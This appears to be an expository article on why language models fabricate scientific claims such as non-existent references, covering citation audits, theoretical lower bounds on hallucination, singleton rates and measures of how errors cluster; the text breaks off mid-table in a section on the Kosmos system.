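# Architectures for truthful scientific AI beyond transformer language models

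## Fabricated claims and the parts of a system that could prevent them

Scientific AI systems produce claims that other people build on, such as literature summaries, answers about drugs, predicted protein structures, and proofs. Most systems that write such claims in prose are transformer language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. These models sometimes write specific, plausible statements that have no basis. Some proposals for more truthful systems would change the network or the goal of its training, while others would change the kind of answer the system gives or the checks on that answer. Reference lists offer the best record of the problem because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists.

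### Invented references in biomedical papers

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that counted 4,046 references to non-existent work in 2,810 biomedical papers. In one paper 18 of 30 references were fake, according to *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, an announcement from Topaz's own school, Columbia Nursing. Topaz took up the subject after an AI app he was using to polish a manuscript inserted a fake citation. Several layers of peer review missed it before an editor noticed, as he described in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

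The team's program scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that the program kept the 97.1 million of their 125.6 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes how the program then looked up each identifier, compared the record there with the printed reference, and searched for doubtful titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them. By this measure, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

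The audit does not prove that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and his colleagues suspect language models drove the increase, but also allow for paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) and changes in indexing. The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. The rate stayed flat through 2023 and turned upward in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the team attributes this lag to the 100 to 200 days papers take to get from submission to publication. That delay covers at most seven of the eighteen months, so slow adoption would have to account for the rest.

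The count probably errs in both directions. Some real works are missing from every database, so a few of the 4,046 may exist. The program also probably missed some fabrications, because it skipped the 23% of references without an identifier, and a rule based on titles accepts any reference that attaches false details to a real title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes a reference with a genuine title and the correct venue in which every listed author was wrong, though all of them were prominent in the field. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that he considers AI-generated citations that are only partly invented the bigger problem (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

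A second audit by Topaz's group, published in October 2026, suggests how large the error in such counts may be. It flagged 1,135 references in 619 of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. According to the university release reprinted in Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), two independent experts reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated, leaving about one in seven unconfirmed.

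Neither audit covers anything after March 2026, and the trend since then is unclear. In late November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". But a preprint Topaz's group had posted two months earlier, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), reported that the models invented 55% of the medical references they were asked for. That rate differs from the rate in published papers, where authors and editors have had a chance to catch fabricated references.

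### What counts as a fabricated claim

A fabricated claim, often called a hallucination, is a specific, plausible statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in any source or computation. A feature in *Nature* (2026) describes a typical example, a reference found by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fraudulent papers. Its title was close to that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign, did not lead to his preprint.

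Fabrication differs from other errors in where the falsehood comes from. The word "false" in this definition would cover every mistake in print if read literally. Four related cases have a different origin from fabrication.

An honest error starts with real evidence but misreports or misuses it. For example, a chemist who reads a melting point of 187 °C in a handbook might type 178 °C, then correct the mistake by checking the handbook again. The line between error and fabrication can be less clear for references, because a model may cite a real paper with the wrong year or author. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate failure mode from citing a paper that does not exist. Several wrong fields in the same reference are harder to explain as a slip. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated references that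 the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. All 100 had more than one wrong field, and 66 were entirely invented.

A fabricated reference is still a fabrication even though the author who submits it may have made an honest error. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two fake references, and that many were probably honest mistakes by people who had not verified an AI tool's output.

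The definition of a fabricated claim does not depend on belief or intention, so it applies to a program's output whether or not programs have beliefs. A lie, by contrast, requires a speaker who believes the statement is false and means to mislead, as when an employee knows that a drug trial failed but writes that it succeeded.

A language model can also copy a false claim from a source. Other papers already cite some of the references that Topaz's team found to be fake. If a model summarises one of those papers and copies its reference list accurately, the summary will contain fake references that the model did not invent. Someone has to assess the source to catch this error, because more accurate copying would not prevent it.

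An answer can also contradict the prompt. For example, a user might paste in the abstract of a trial with 40 patients and ask for a summary, which then gives the number as 400. A reader can catch this error by checking the answer against the prompt, but a fabricated reference may be consistent with everything the user wrote. Many surveys call both errors hallucinations. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for instance, uses the term for anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or without reliable grounding. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different kinds of error.

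### How a transformer language model writes a sentence

A transformer is a neural network whose layers use attention to let each position in a text draw on every other position available to it. A language model is a model trained to match the probability distribution of text, whatever network it uses. Most chatbots start out as both, and they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

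1. The program splits the text so far into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers.

2. In every layer the network computes three further vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and forms the weighted sum of the values. In "Aspirin blocks an enzyme. It also", the vector at "It" can in this way take up information from "Aspirin". Further arithmetic at each position follows, and then the next layer begins.

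3. From the last position's final vector the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j.

4. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or simply takes the most probable one. It appends that token to the text and returns to step 1, until it draws a token that marks the end.

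Training sets the numbers inside the network. A base model has had only its first training on text, which adjusts those numbers to make the model give high probability to the token that came next at each point in the training documents.

Suppose the text so far is "The trial enrolled" and the true number of patients is 30. The network might give "100" a hypothetical probability of 0.12 and "30" a probability of 0.05, because round hundreds are common in such sentences. These probabilities estimate how the text is likely to continue, not how many patients took part. Even if no such trial took place, the probabilities still add up to 1, so the network produces some token. It produces "no such trial exists" only if those words are a likely continuation. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but in this example it gives the wrong number, "100", every time.

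None of the four steps includes a quantity that represents whether the finished sentence is true. The vectors inside a network can carry information that correlates with truth, and a well-trained model gives many true sentences high probability because true sentences are common in its training text. But no step tests the sentence against the world or withholds it when support is missing.

In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted an article in which most of the dozen or more references were untraceable. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese news feature on such retractions, reports that the article's two authors had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers to turn into formatted references. Each identifier corresponds to exactly one reference, which a database query would have returned. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, says that chatbots without a search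 tool synthesise plausible references from patterns in their training data instead of looking them up.

### Four parts that could change

People often call all of this "the architecture", which hides the fact that an engineer can alter several parts more or less separately.

The network is the part that turns the text so far into scores. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, replaces attention with a state-space model, a network that compresses everything read so far into a state of fixed size. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list state-space models among the alternatives that are gaining ground on the transformer. Mamba still learns to predict the next token, however, and still samples from the result. Steps 3 and 4 stay as they were, and so does the absence of any test for truth. (There is also a theoretical argument that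 errors of this kind do not depend on the network at all.)

The training objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on a transformer language model, then rewarded it for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a program can mark. This makes correctness part of the training objective, at least where automatic marking is possible. R1 still answers questions through the same four steps as before, with different numbers in the network.

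A system can output a probability, a structure or a formal proof instead of text. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and returns the 3D positions of its atoms, with a confidence score for each part of the chain. The predicted structure may be wrong, but an experiment can test it, and the output format cannot contain an invented citation. The Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would output the probability that a given statement is true.

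The checks come after generation and can work without changing the model. RefChecker, an open tool, extracts the references from a manuscript, looks them up in five scholarly databases, and uses a language model to search the web for suspicious ones. In 2026, the organisers of ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, found during their final checks that more than 100 accepted papers cited non-existent literature.

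The parts are not fully independent. AlphaFold 2 needed a new objective as well as a new kind of output, because it could not have learned to output coordinates by matching text. But "beyond transformer language models" can refer either to replacing the transformer, as Mamba does while remaining a language model, or to building something other than a language model, such as AlphaFold 2, which still relies on attention throughout. These changes are unrelated. Replacing the network does not by itself change what a system learns to do, and a laboratory can keep the transformer while changing nearly everything else.

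### Three questions, and the terms they need

Producing scientific claims that others can safely build on raises three questions. Can a system that does this be based on something other than a transformer language model? How can a generative model's errors be characterised, beyond counting them? Can a filter added after generation replace a design that is truthful from the start? Possible answers to all three depend on how a system handles uncertainty, which the field describes with three standard terms.

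A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% turn out to be true. If half the statements in a test are true, a system that answers "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help a user tell which statements are true. A language model can also be well calibrated on which token comes next in a document without giving calibrated probabilities for whether the document is right.

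Abstention means declining to answer instead of guessing. A system that always abstains never fabricates anything, so an error rate means little without coverage, the share of questions the system answers or of claims it keeps after filtering.

A small test by Badalova and Mayr shows the trade-off between removing problematic references and keeping sound ones. They ran five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents, 33 of them problematic. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. Deleting everything it flagged would leave 36 references, a coverage of about 35%, with only one problematic reference among them. Deleting everything flagged by another checker, HalluCiteChecker, would leave 66 references, a coverage of 63%, with 15 problematic ones among them. Badalova and Mayr recommend checking flagged references by hand rather than deleting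 them, which keeps the sound ones but requires human work.

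## Why models trained on true text still generate false claims

Removing false claims from the training text should reduce the number a language model generates, because the model can copy them, but it would not eliminate them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on how often a base model will generate false statements even if every statement in its training text is true. They argue that a model that reliably generates true statements must in effect distinguish them from false ones, so a model that would do this poorly will also generate false ones.

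### Using a language model as a judge

A large, finite set of plausible statements consists of V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives every error zero probability. Training produces a base model, p̂, another distribution over the same statements. Its generative error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the chance that a statement sampled from the model is false.

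Kalai and colleagues then imagine a test. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from p, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. A simple rule turns the model into a classifier: if p̂ gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, label it valid, and otherwise label it an error. The share of items that this rule labels wrongly is err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The bound is:

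err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 corrects for the half-and-half mix of the test. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, and it is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. Let A be the set of statements above the threshold. Then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)| is the gap between how often the model generates statements in A and how often they occur in the training distribution.

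Suppose the statements are the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally likely to come up. Ignoring leap years, there are 365,000 possible statements, of which 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. The training text mentions 800 of the birthdays. A model that has learned this text well gives 80% of its probability to those 800. The text doesn't include the other 200 birthdays, so the model spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 73,000 possibilities for those people. Each one gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

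The rule therefore labels the 200 unseen true birthdays as errors. They make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole, and the rule gets everything else right, so err_iiv = 0.10. If the model instead gives 82% of its probability to the birthdays it has seen, err_iiv stays the same but δ becomes 0.02. The bound is then 2(0.10) − 1/364 − 0.02, or about 0.177. The model's actual error rate is then 0.18 × 364/365, or about 0.180, so the bound is close to exact.

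The general proof treats each side of the threshold separately. Each false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are true statements. If their total probability in the training distribution is q, they make up q/2 of the test. The model assigns a total probability of at least q − δ to statements below the threshold. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to false statements, and adding the probabilities of false statements on both sides gives the bound.

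The bound is weak when there are few possible wrong answers. A true/false question has only one, which makes |V|/|E| too large for the bound to be useful. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple-choice questions. They also extend the main result, in the same form, to models that respond to prompts.

### Why training keeps δ small

A model with a large δ could avoid the bound, so the argument depends on δ being small after training. δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold and is easy to keep small. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

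Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p̂(x) over statements x in the training distribution. If we multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by a factor s, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1, the loss changes by −p(A)·ln s + ln(s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A)). The slope of this change at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), which is δ apart from its sign. If δ isn't zero, slightly raising or lowering s would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ.

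In the birthday example, a model could avoid all errors by giving all its probability to the 800 birthdays in its training data. But δ would then be 0.20, and the loss would be infinite, because the other 200 birthdays also occur in the distribution, the model would give them zero probability, and −ln 0 is infinite.

The evidence from real models is less direct. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, but it measured this on a multiple-choice test. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) notes that this differs from calibration over the statements a model generates freely, the kind the theory concerns.

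### Facts that appear only once

It is hard to measure err_iiv for a whole training corpus, but a simple count can replace it for arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if no rule determines it, as with a person's birthday or what they ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can work out a systematic fact, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound for arbitrary facts, which Kalai and colleagues later recovered as a special case.

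The derivation starts with the facts missing from the training text. If one person's birthday is missing and the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates as valid, it rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts, on average, a share k/365 of the false ones. These two error rates add up to 1 for any k, so the classifier can do no better than a coin toss on that person. If missing facts have a total probability M, then err_iiv is at least about M/2, so 2·err_iiv is at least about M.

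M is unknown because it concerns facts that nobody has seen. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If a fact appears in only one training example, that example would have been new to someone who had read all the others. The share of such examples therefore estimates the chance that the next example will contain a new fact. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It equals the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by N, the number of training examples.

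In the birthday example, about 1,610 documents, each giving one randomly chosen person's birthday, would cover about 800 of the 1,000 birthdays. About 322 of these would appear exactly once, and 322/1,610 is 20%, the same as the share of birthdays missing from the documents.

With prompts included, and with "I don't know" as a valid answer, the result holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

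Here |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in the sample, and for small datasets it is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The term is about 0.12 with a million examples and about 0.015 with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is no higher than about sr, so the bound cannot be raised much.

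"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The paper also reports asking the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. The chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong.

This result does not explain invented references very well. Kalai and Vempala note that a published article usually appears many times in a large corpus, since authors list it on their CVs and several indexes record it. Except for very recent papers, the singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and they see no statistical need for a model to invent them. Yet models often do, as the tests by Topaz's group showed. The general bound still applies, because err_iiv can be high for reasons other than missing facts.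 Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store every article title along with everything else it learns.

### Testing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A rate of 50% is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

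They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates were again associated with fewer false statements. To test the role of calibration separately, they kept the singleton rate fixed at 27.65% and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. This made T5-Small more confident about those examples and worse calibrated overall. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but the hallucination rate stayed high.

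The same late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, but repetition at the start of training reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to how repetition would affect chatbots. The mixed result is consistent with the theory, because a lower bound allows a miscalibrated model to make fewer errors but doesn't guarantee that it will.

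These experiments support the predicted direction of the effect, but only for small models and simple, artificial facts. Miao and Kearns also found that the size of the effect varied too much between models to give a reliable formula. The reviewers listed in the published version have the same initials and employers as Kalai and Vempala, so a test by a group less connected to the theory would be useful.

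### Avoiding errors by covering less

A generator can also avoid false statements by keeping to a narrow range of safe ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this possibility through a game that involves no probabilities. An opponent chooses a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. The opponent reveals the language's strings one at a time, and after each one the generator must output a string that the opponent has not yet shown. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid.

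Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single method succeeds for every list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that identifying the opponent's language is often impossible. A generator can produce valid strings from a language without knowing the whole language.

Suppose the candidates are all whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4. The opponent chooses the even numbers and first reveals 4, 8 and 20, which fit all three. A generator that adopts the first candidate that fits will choose all whole numbers and may output 7. No later example will correct it, because every even number is also a whole number. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) describe this problem in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. A safer generator uses the smallest set that fits and outputs 12, which is valid under all three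 candidates. If the opponent later reveals 6, this generator drops the multiples of 4 and moves to the even numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method works similarly. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the method arranges candidates that fit the strings seen so far into a chain, each contained in the one before, and generates from a set far along the chain. With three candidates, the generator eventually recovers the full set of even numbers. With infinitely many, there may always be a smaller set that fits, so the generator can keep moving to smaller sets and never produce large parts of the true language.

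Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss of breadth is unavoidable, and Charikar and Pabbaraju also studied the question in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of work by Kalavasis and colleagues, the loss is unavoidable for broad classes of languages. A model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover all the valid ones. More recent work adds practical constraints, such as limited storage in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026). *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the separate question of whether a program could detect the invalid strings afterwards.

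Narrowness is a particular problem in science, where a discovery is a true statement that the training text does not contain. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions allow almost no discoveries, because they make every unseen statement equally likely to be true and nearly all unseen statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume a "frontier" of candidate statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If the frontier statements that a model generates have an average probability γ of being true, it will produce γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false frontier statement. The ratio of discoveries to false statements is therefore one to one when γ is 0.5 and one to nine when γ is 0.1.

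They tested the idea by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on materials data with different singleton rates. The models then had to propose the exact formulas of materials that entered a public database after the training data ended. Models trained on data with more singletons found more of these materials, and a second task on DNA sequences gave the same result. When the team tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, both discoveries and hallucinations rose with the singleton rate.

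Miao and Kearns's remedy of repeating facts might therefore suppress discoveries along with errors. In the materials experiment, the benefit of extra singletons disappeared when training made three or five passes over the same data instead of one. This result matches the theory only loosely, because Uzunoglu and colleagues counted a material as a singleton if its combination of chemical elements appeared once, whereas the theorems count individual facts.

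### Whether hallucination is inevitable

People who argue that hallucination can never be eliminated often cite a different theorem, from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). It covers every model that a computer can run, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

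Suppose we number all possible questions, and all the models in some list that a computer could generate. We can then define the correct answer to each question n as something that none of models 1 to n gives. Every model in the list will then be wrong infinitely often. Model 5, for example, will be wrong on question 5 and on every question after it.

This proof is valid, but it depends on an unusual notion of truth. It defines the correct answers as whatever the models did not say, whereas the melting point of a compound does not depend on which models exist. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the argument, acknowledges that it needs a ground truth defined outside the list of models. Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination. The theorem also counts the questions a model gets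 wrong regardless of how often anyone would ask them.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, base their reply on how often people ask each question. They accept that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, and they prove a stronger version in which all models fail against the same set of correct answers. But an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. If people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on, then the questions after the 20th together make up about one in a million of those asked. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are.

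Their proof also makes demanding assumptions. Every training answer must be acceptable, though according to the paper it would be enough for the most common answer to each question to be acceptable. Future questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions. The proof uses a "rote memoriser", which stores the training answers and returns an empty string for any other question. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are about 4 × 10^71 possible strings of up to 50 lower-case letters and spaces. They also prove that no method can avoid this growth without further assumptions about language. They present the theorem as a rebuttal of the diagonal argument, not as a recipe for building a model.

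Whether the rote memoriser hallucinates depends on the definition of hallucination. If its training data is correct, it never states anything false. Its only mistakes are blank answers, which the formal definition counts as hallucinations unless a blank is acceptable.

The reply is compatible with the singleton bound. As training data grows, more of the common questions appear repeatedly, and the singleton rate falls towards zero. Real text may approach that limit slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appear exactly once, even as the dataset grows. Their bound is more useful than either side of the inevitability debate for estimating how often a real model will fabricate claims, because it gives a rate that depends on measurable features of the data.

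### What escapes the bounds

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. Their bound allows a badly calibrated model to make no errors, and they describe some simple systems that do this.

A program could answer questions using only a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never fabricate anything if its database were correct, but it might answer very few questions. Its δ would be large because "I don't know" would be much more common in its output than in ordinary text. Further training of a base model can make a chatbot say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this by giving no credit for abstaining.

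A model that only repeats its training documents also makes no errors if those documents are true. In the birthday example, it would recite the 800 known birthdays and have a δ of 0.20. It could not combine facts or propose anything new, and if it were trained on real papers, it would repeat the fake references in them.

The theorem applies only to systems that model a distribution of text. AlphaFold 2 learns to predict the positions of atoms, so its training doesn't push it to match how often statements appear. This removes one reason to expect errors but does not guarantee accurate predictions, so a system of this kind needs its own evidence of reliability.

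Changing the network alone does not avoid this problem. The proof uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to statements, and Kalai and colleagues stress that it does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction. If an engineer replaced a transformer with Mamba and trained it on the same text with the same loss, the same 200 birthdays would still be missing, and training would still push δ towards zero.

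The choice of network can still affect err_iiv when there is a pattern to learn. A trigram model, which uses only the previous two words, cannot determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the word "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time on this pair, while a network that uses more of the sentence can get both right. Kalai and Vempala suggest that different architectures might reduce errors in arithmetic and in references, where the training data contains enough information to avoid them. A better network might therefore generate fewer false references, but it could not infer an arbitrary fact that its training text never mentioned.

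## Measuring how a generative model's errors are distributed

Kalai and colleagues' bound concerns the probability that a sampled statement is false, but two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in how reliable their reports are. Suppose a system writes 100-claim reports, and 2% of its claims are false. If errors occur independently, about 13% of reports (0.98^100) contain no false claims. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the reports, where 20% of claims are false, about 90% of reports contain no false claims.

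Clustered errors are easier for a reader to catch. Someone who checks ten random claims in one of the bad reports will find a false claim 89% of the time, and can then discard the report. When errors are independent, the same reader will find a false claim in only 18% of reports, although most reports contain one.

When errors are clustered, an auditor who checks all 1,000 claims in ten reports has a 35% chance of drawing ten clean reports and finding no errors. If errors were independent, that chance would be about two in a billion. An audit should therefore sample several claims from each of many reports. Sampling one claim per report would give a good estimate of the average error rate but no information about clustering.

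### Four measures and their blind spots

The error rate per claim is the number of false claims divided by the number of claims checked. It depends on how the grader splits the text into claims. If a sentence says that a trial enrolled 40 adults in Leeds in 2019 and only the year is wrong, its error rate is 100% when graded as one claim and 25% when graded as four. The rate also gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong middle initial.

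A calibration curve requires a stated probability for each claim. The grader sorts the claims into bands by stated probability and plots, for each band b, the average stated probability, conf(b), against the share of claims that are true, acc(b). Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The expected calibration error summarises the distance from that line, where n_b is the number of claims in a band and N is the total:

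ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a band. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 80% to each of 200 claims, half about common drugs and half about rare drugs. If 95 of the claims about common drugs are true and 65 of those about rare drugs are true, the total is 160 of 200, or exactly 80%. The curve therefore looks perfect, even though the stated probability is too low for common drugs and too high for rare ones.

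The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p_i and the outcome o_i, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

BS = (1/N) · Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²

Lower Brier scores are better. If a claim has probability q of being true and the system states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a system cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. The second term does not depend on p, and it is small when nearly every claim is true. A system that gives 98% to every claim, and is right 98% of the time, scores about 0.02 without being able to tell its true claims from its false ones. On harder questions, a calibrated system that gives 90% to half its claims and 30% to the other half scores 0.15, although its probabilities are much more informative. Brier scores are therefore comparable only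 between systems answering the same questions.

The error rate can also be a function of coverage. The grader ranks claims by confidence, keeps the most confident share c, and computes:

r(c) = false claims among those kept / claims kept

If 20 of 100 claims are false, but only two of the 50 most confident ones are, the error rate is 20% at full coverage and 4% at half coverage. The curve of error rate against coverage depends only on how the system ranks its claims by confidence, so a system can do well on it even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. The curve also does not show which claims the system dropped. A system might reach 4% by keeping textbook facts and dropping every new finding.

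Many papers report only one point on this curve. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which tests a form of pretraining that discourages models from recalling memorised facts, uses one confidence threshold for each model, chosen on separate data. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, was on average 17.4 percentage points higher than for standard models, and recall was 3.1 points higher. A user who can tolerate only one error in a thousand answers would need results at a much stricter threshold.

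### Rare facts and common associations

The singleton-rate bound predicts more errors about facts that rarely appear in the training text. Outsiders usually cannot count how often a fact appears in a commercial model's training text, so researchers use substitutes such as Wikipedia page views. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) uses a paper's citation count, after checking that it correlates with Google search hits and with how often the paper's title appears in a large text corpus.

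The prediction holds clearly for small models. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted questions for LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, by the page views of their subjects. The model answered 5% correctly for the least popular subjects and 52% for the most popular. Some wrong answers drew on the model's real associations with the subject, such as naming a city where a person worked instead of their birthplace. These errors rose from 1% of answers for the least popular subjects to 14% for the most popular. Errors about famous subjects are therefore less frequent but may sound more plausible.

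Not all larger models are more accurate on popular subjects than on rare ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which graded longer texts, Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on popular subjects as on rare ones, while GPT-5 had the highest scores at every level of popularity. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared models on 200 subjects in each of three popularity bands, based on how many statements the database Wikidata holds about each subject. From the least to the most popular band, the precision of DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 37% to 48%, but that of GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 62%. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 47%, so it covered more of the known facts about popular subjects but also made more errors.

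*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well models match phrases in medical text to codes in a standard list. It found almost no correlation between how common a concept was and how often models invented a code for it (−0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation). The study counted frequency in its own dataset, which may be a poor guide to frequency in the training text. Codes are also arbitrary strings, and a common disease may appear thousands of times in the training text while its code appears rarely.

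A model can also fail to use a fact that it gives correctly when asked directly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist in terms that fit two people, then add a fact that rules one of them out. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the two names were the only options. Many of the errors occurred even where the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

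Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that are so common in training text that they override the details of the question. This could also explain why models asked how to get a car washed 50 metres away often recommend walking. If they are right, error rates depend on both how rare the right answer is and how common the wrong one is, but a count of singletons measures only rarity.

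### Data analysis, literature and synthesis

A scientific report mixes several kinds of statement, and their error rates can differ. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Edison Scientific that receives a dataset and a research goal. It spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers, then writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the system's own code.

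To measure accuracy, they took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts did their own analyses and literature searches without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They supported 79.4% of the statements overall:

| Kind of statement | Share supported | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
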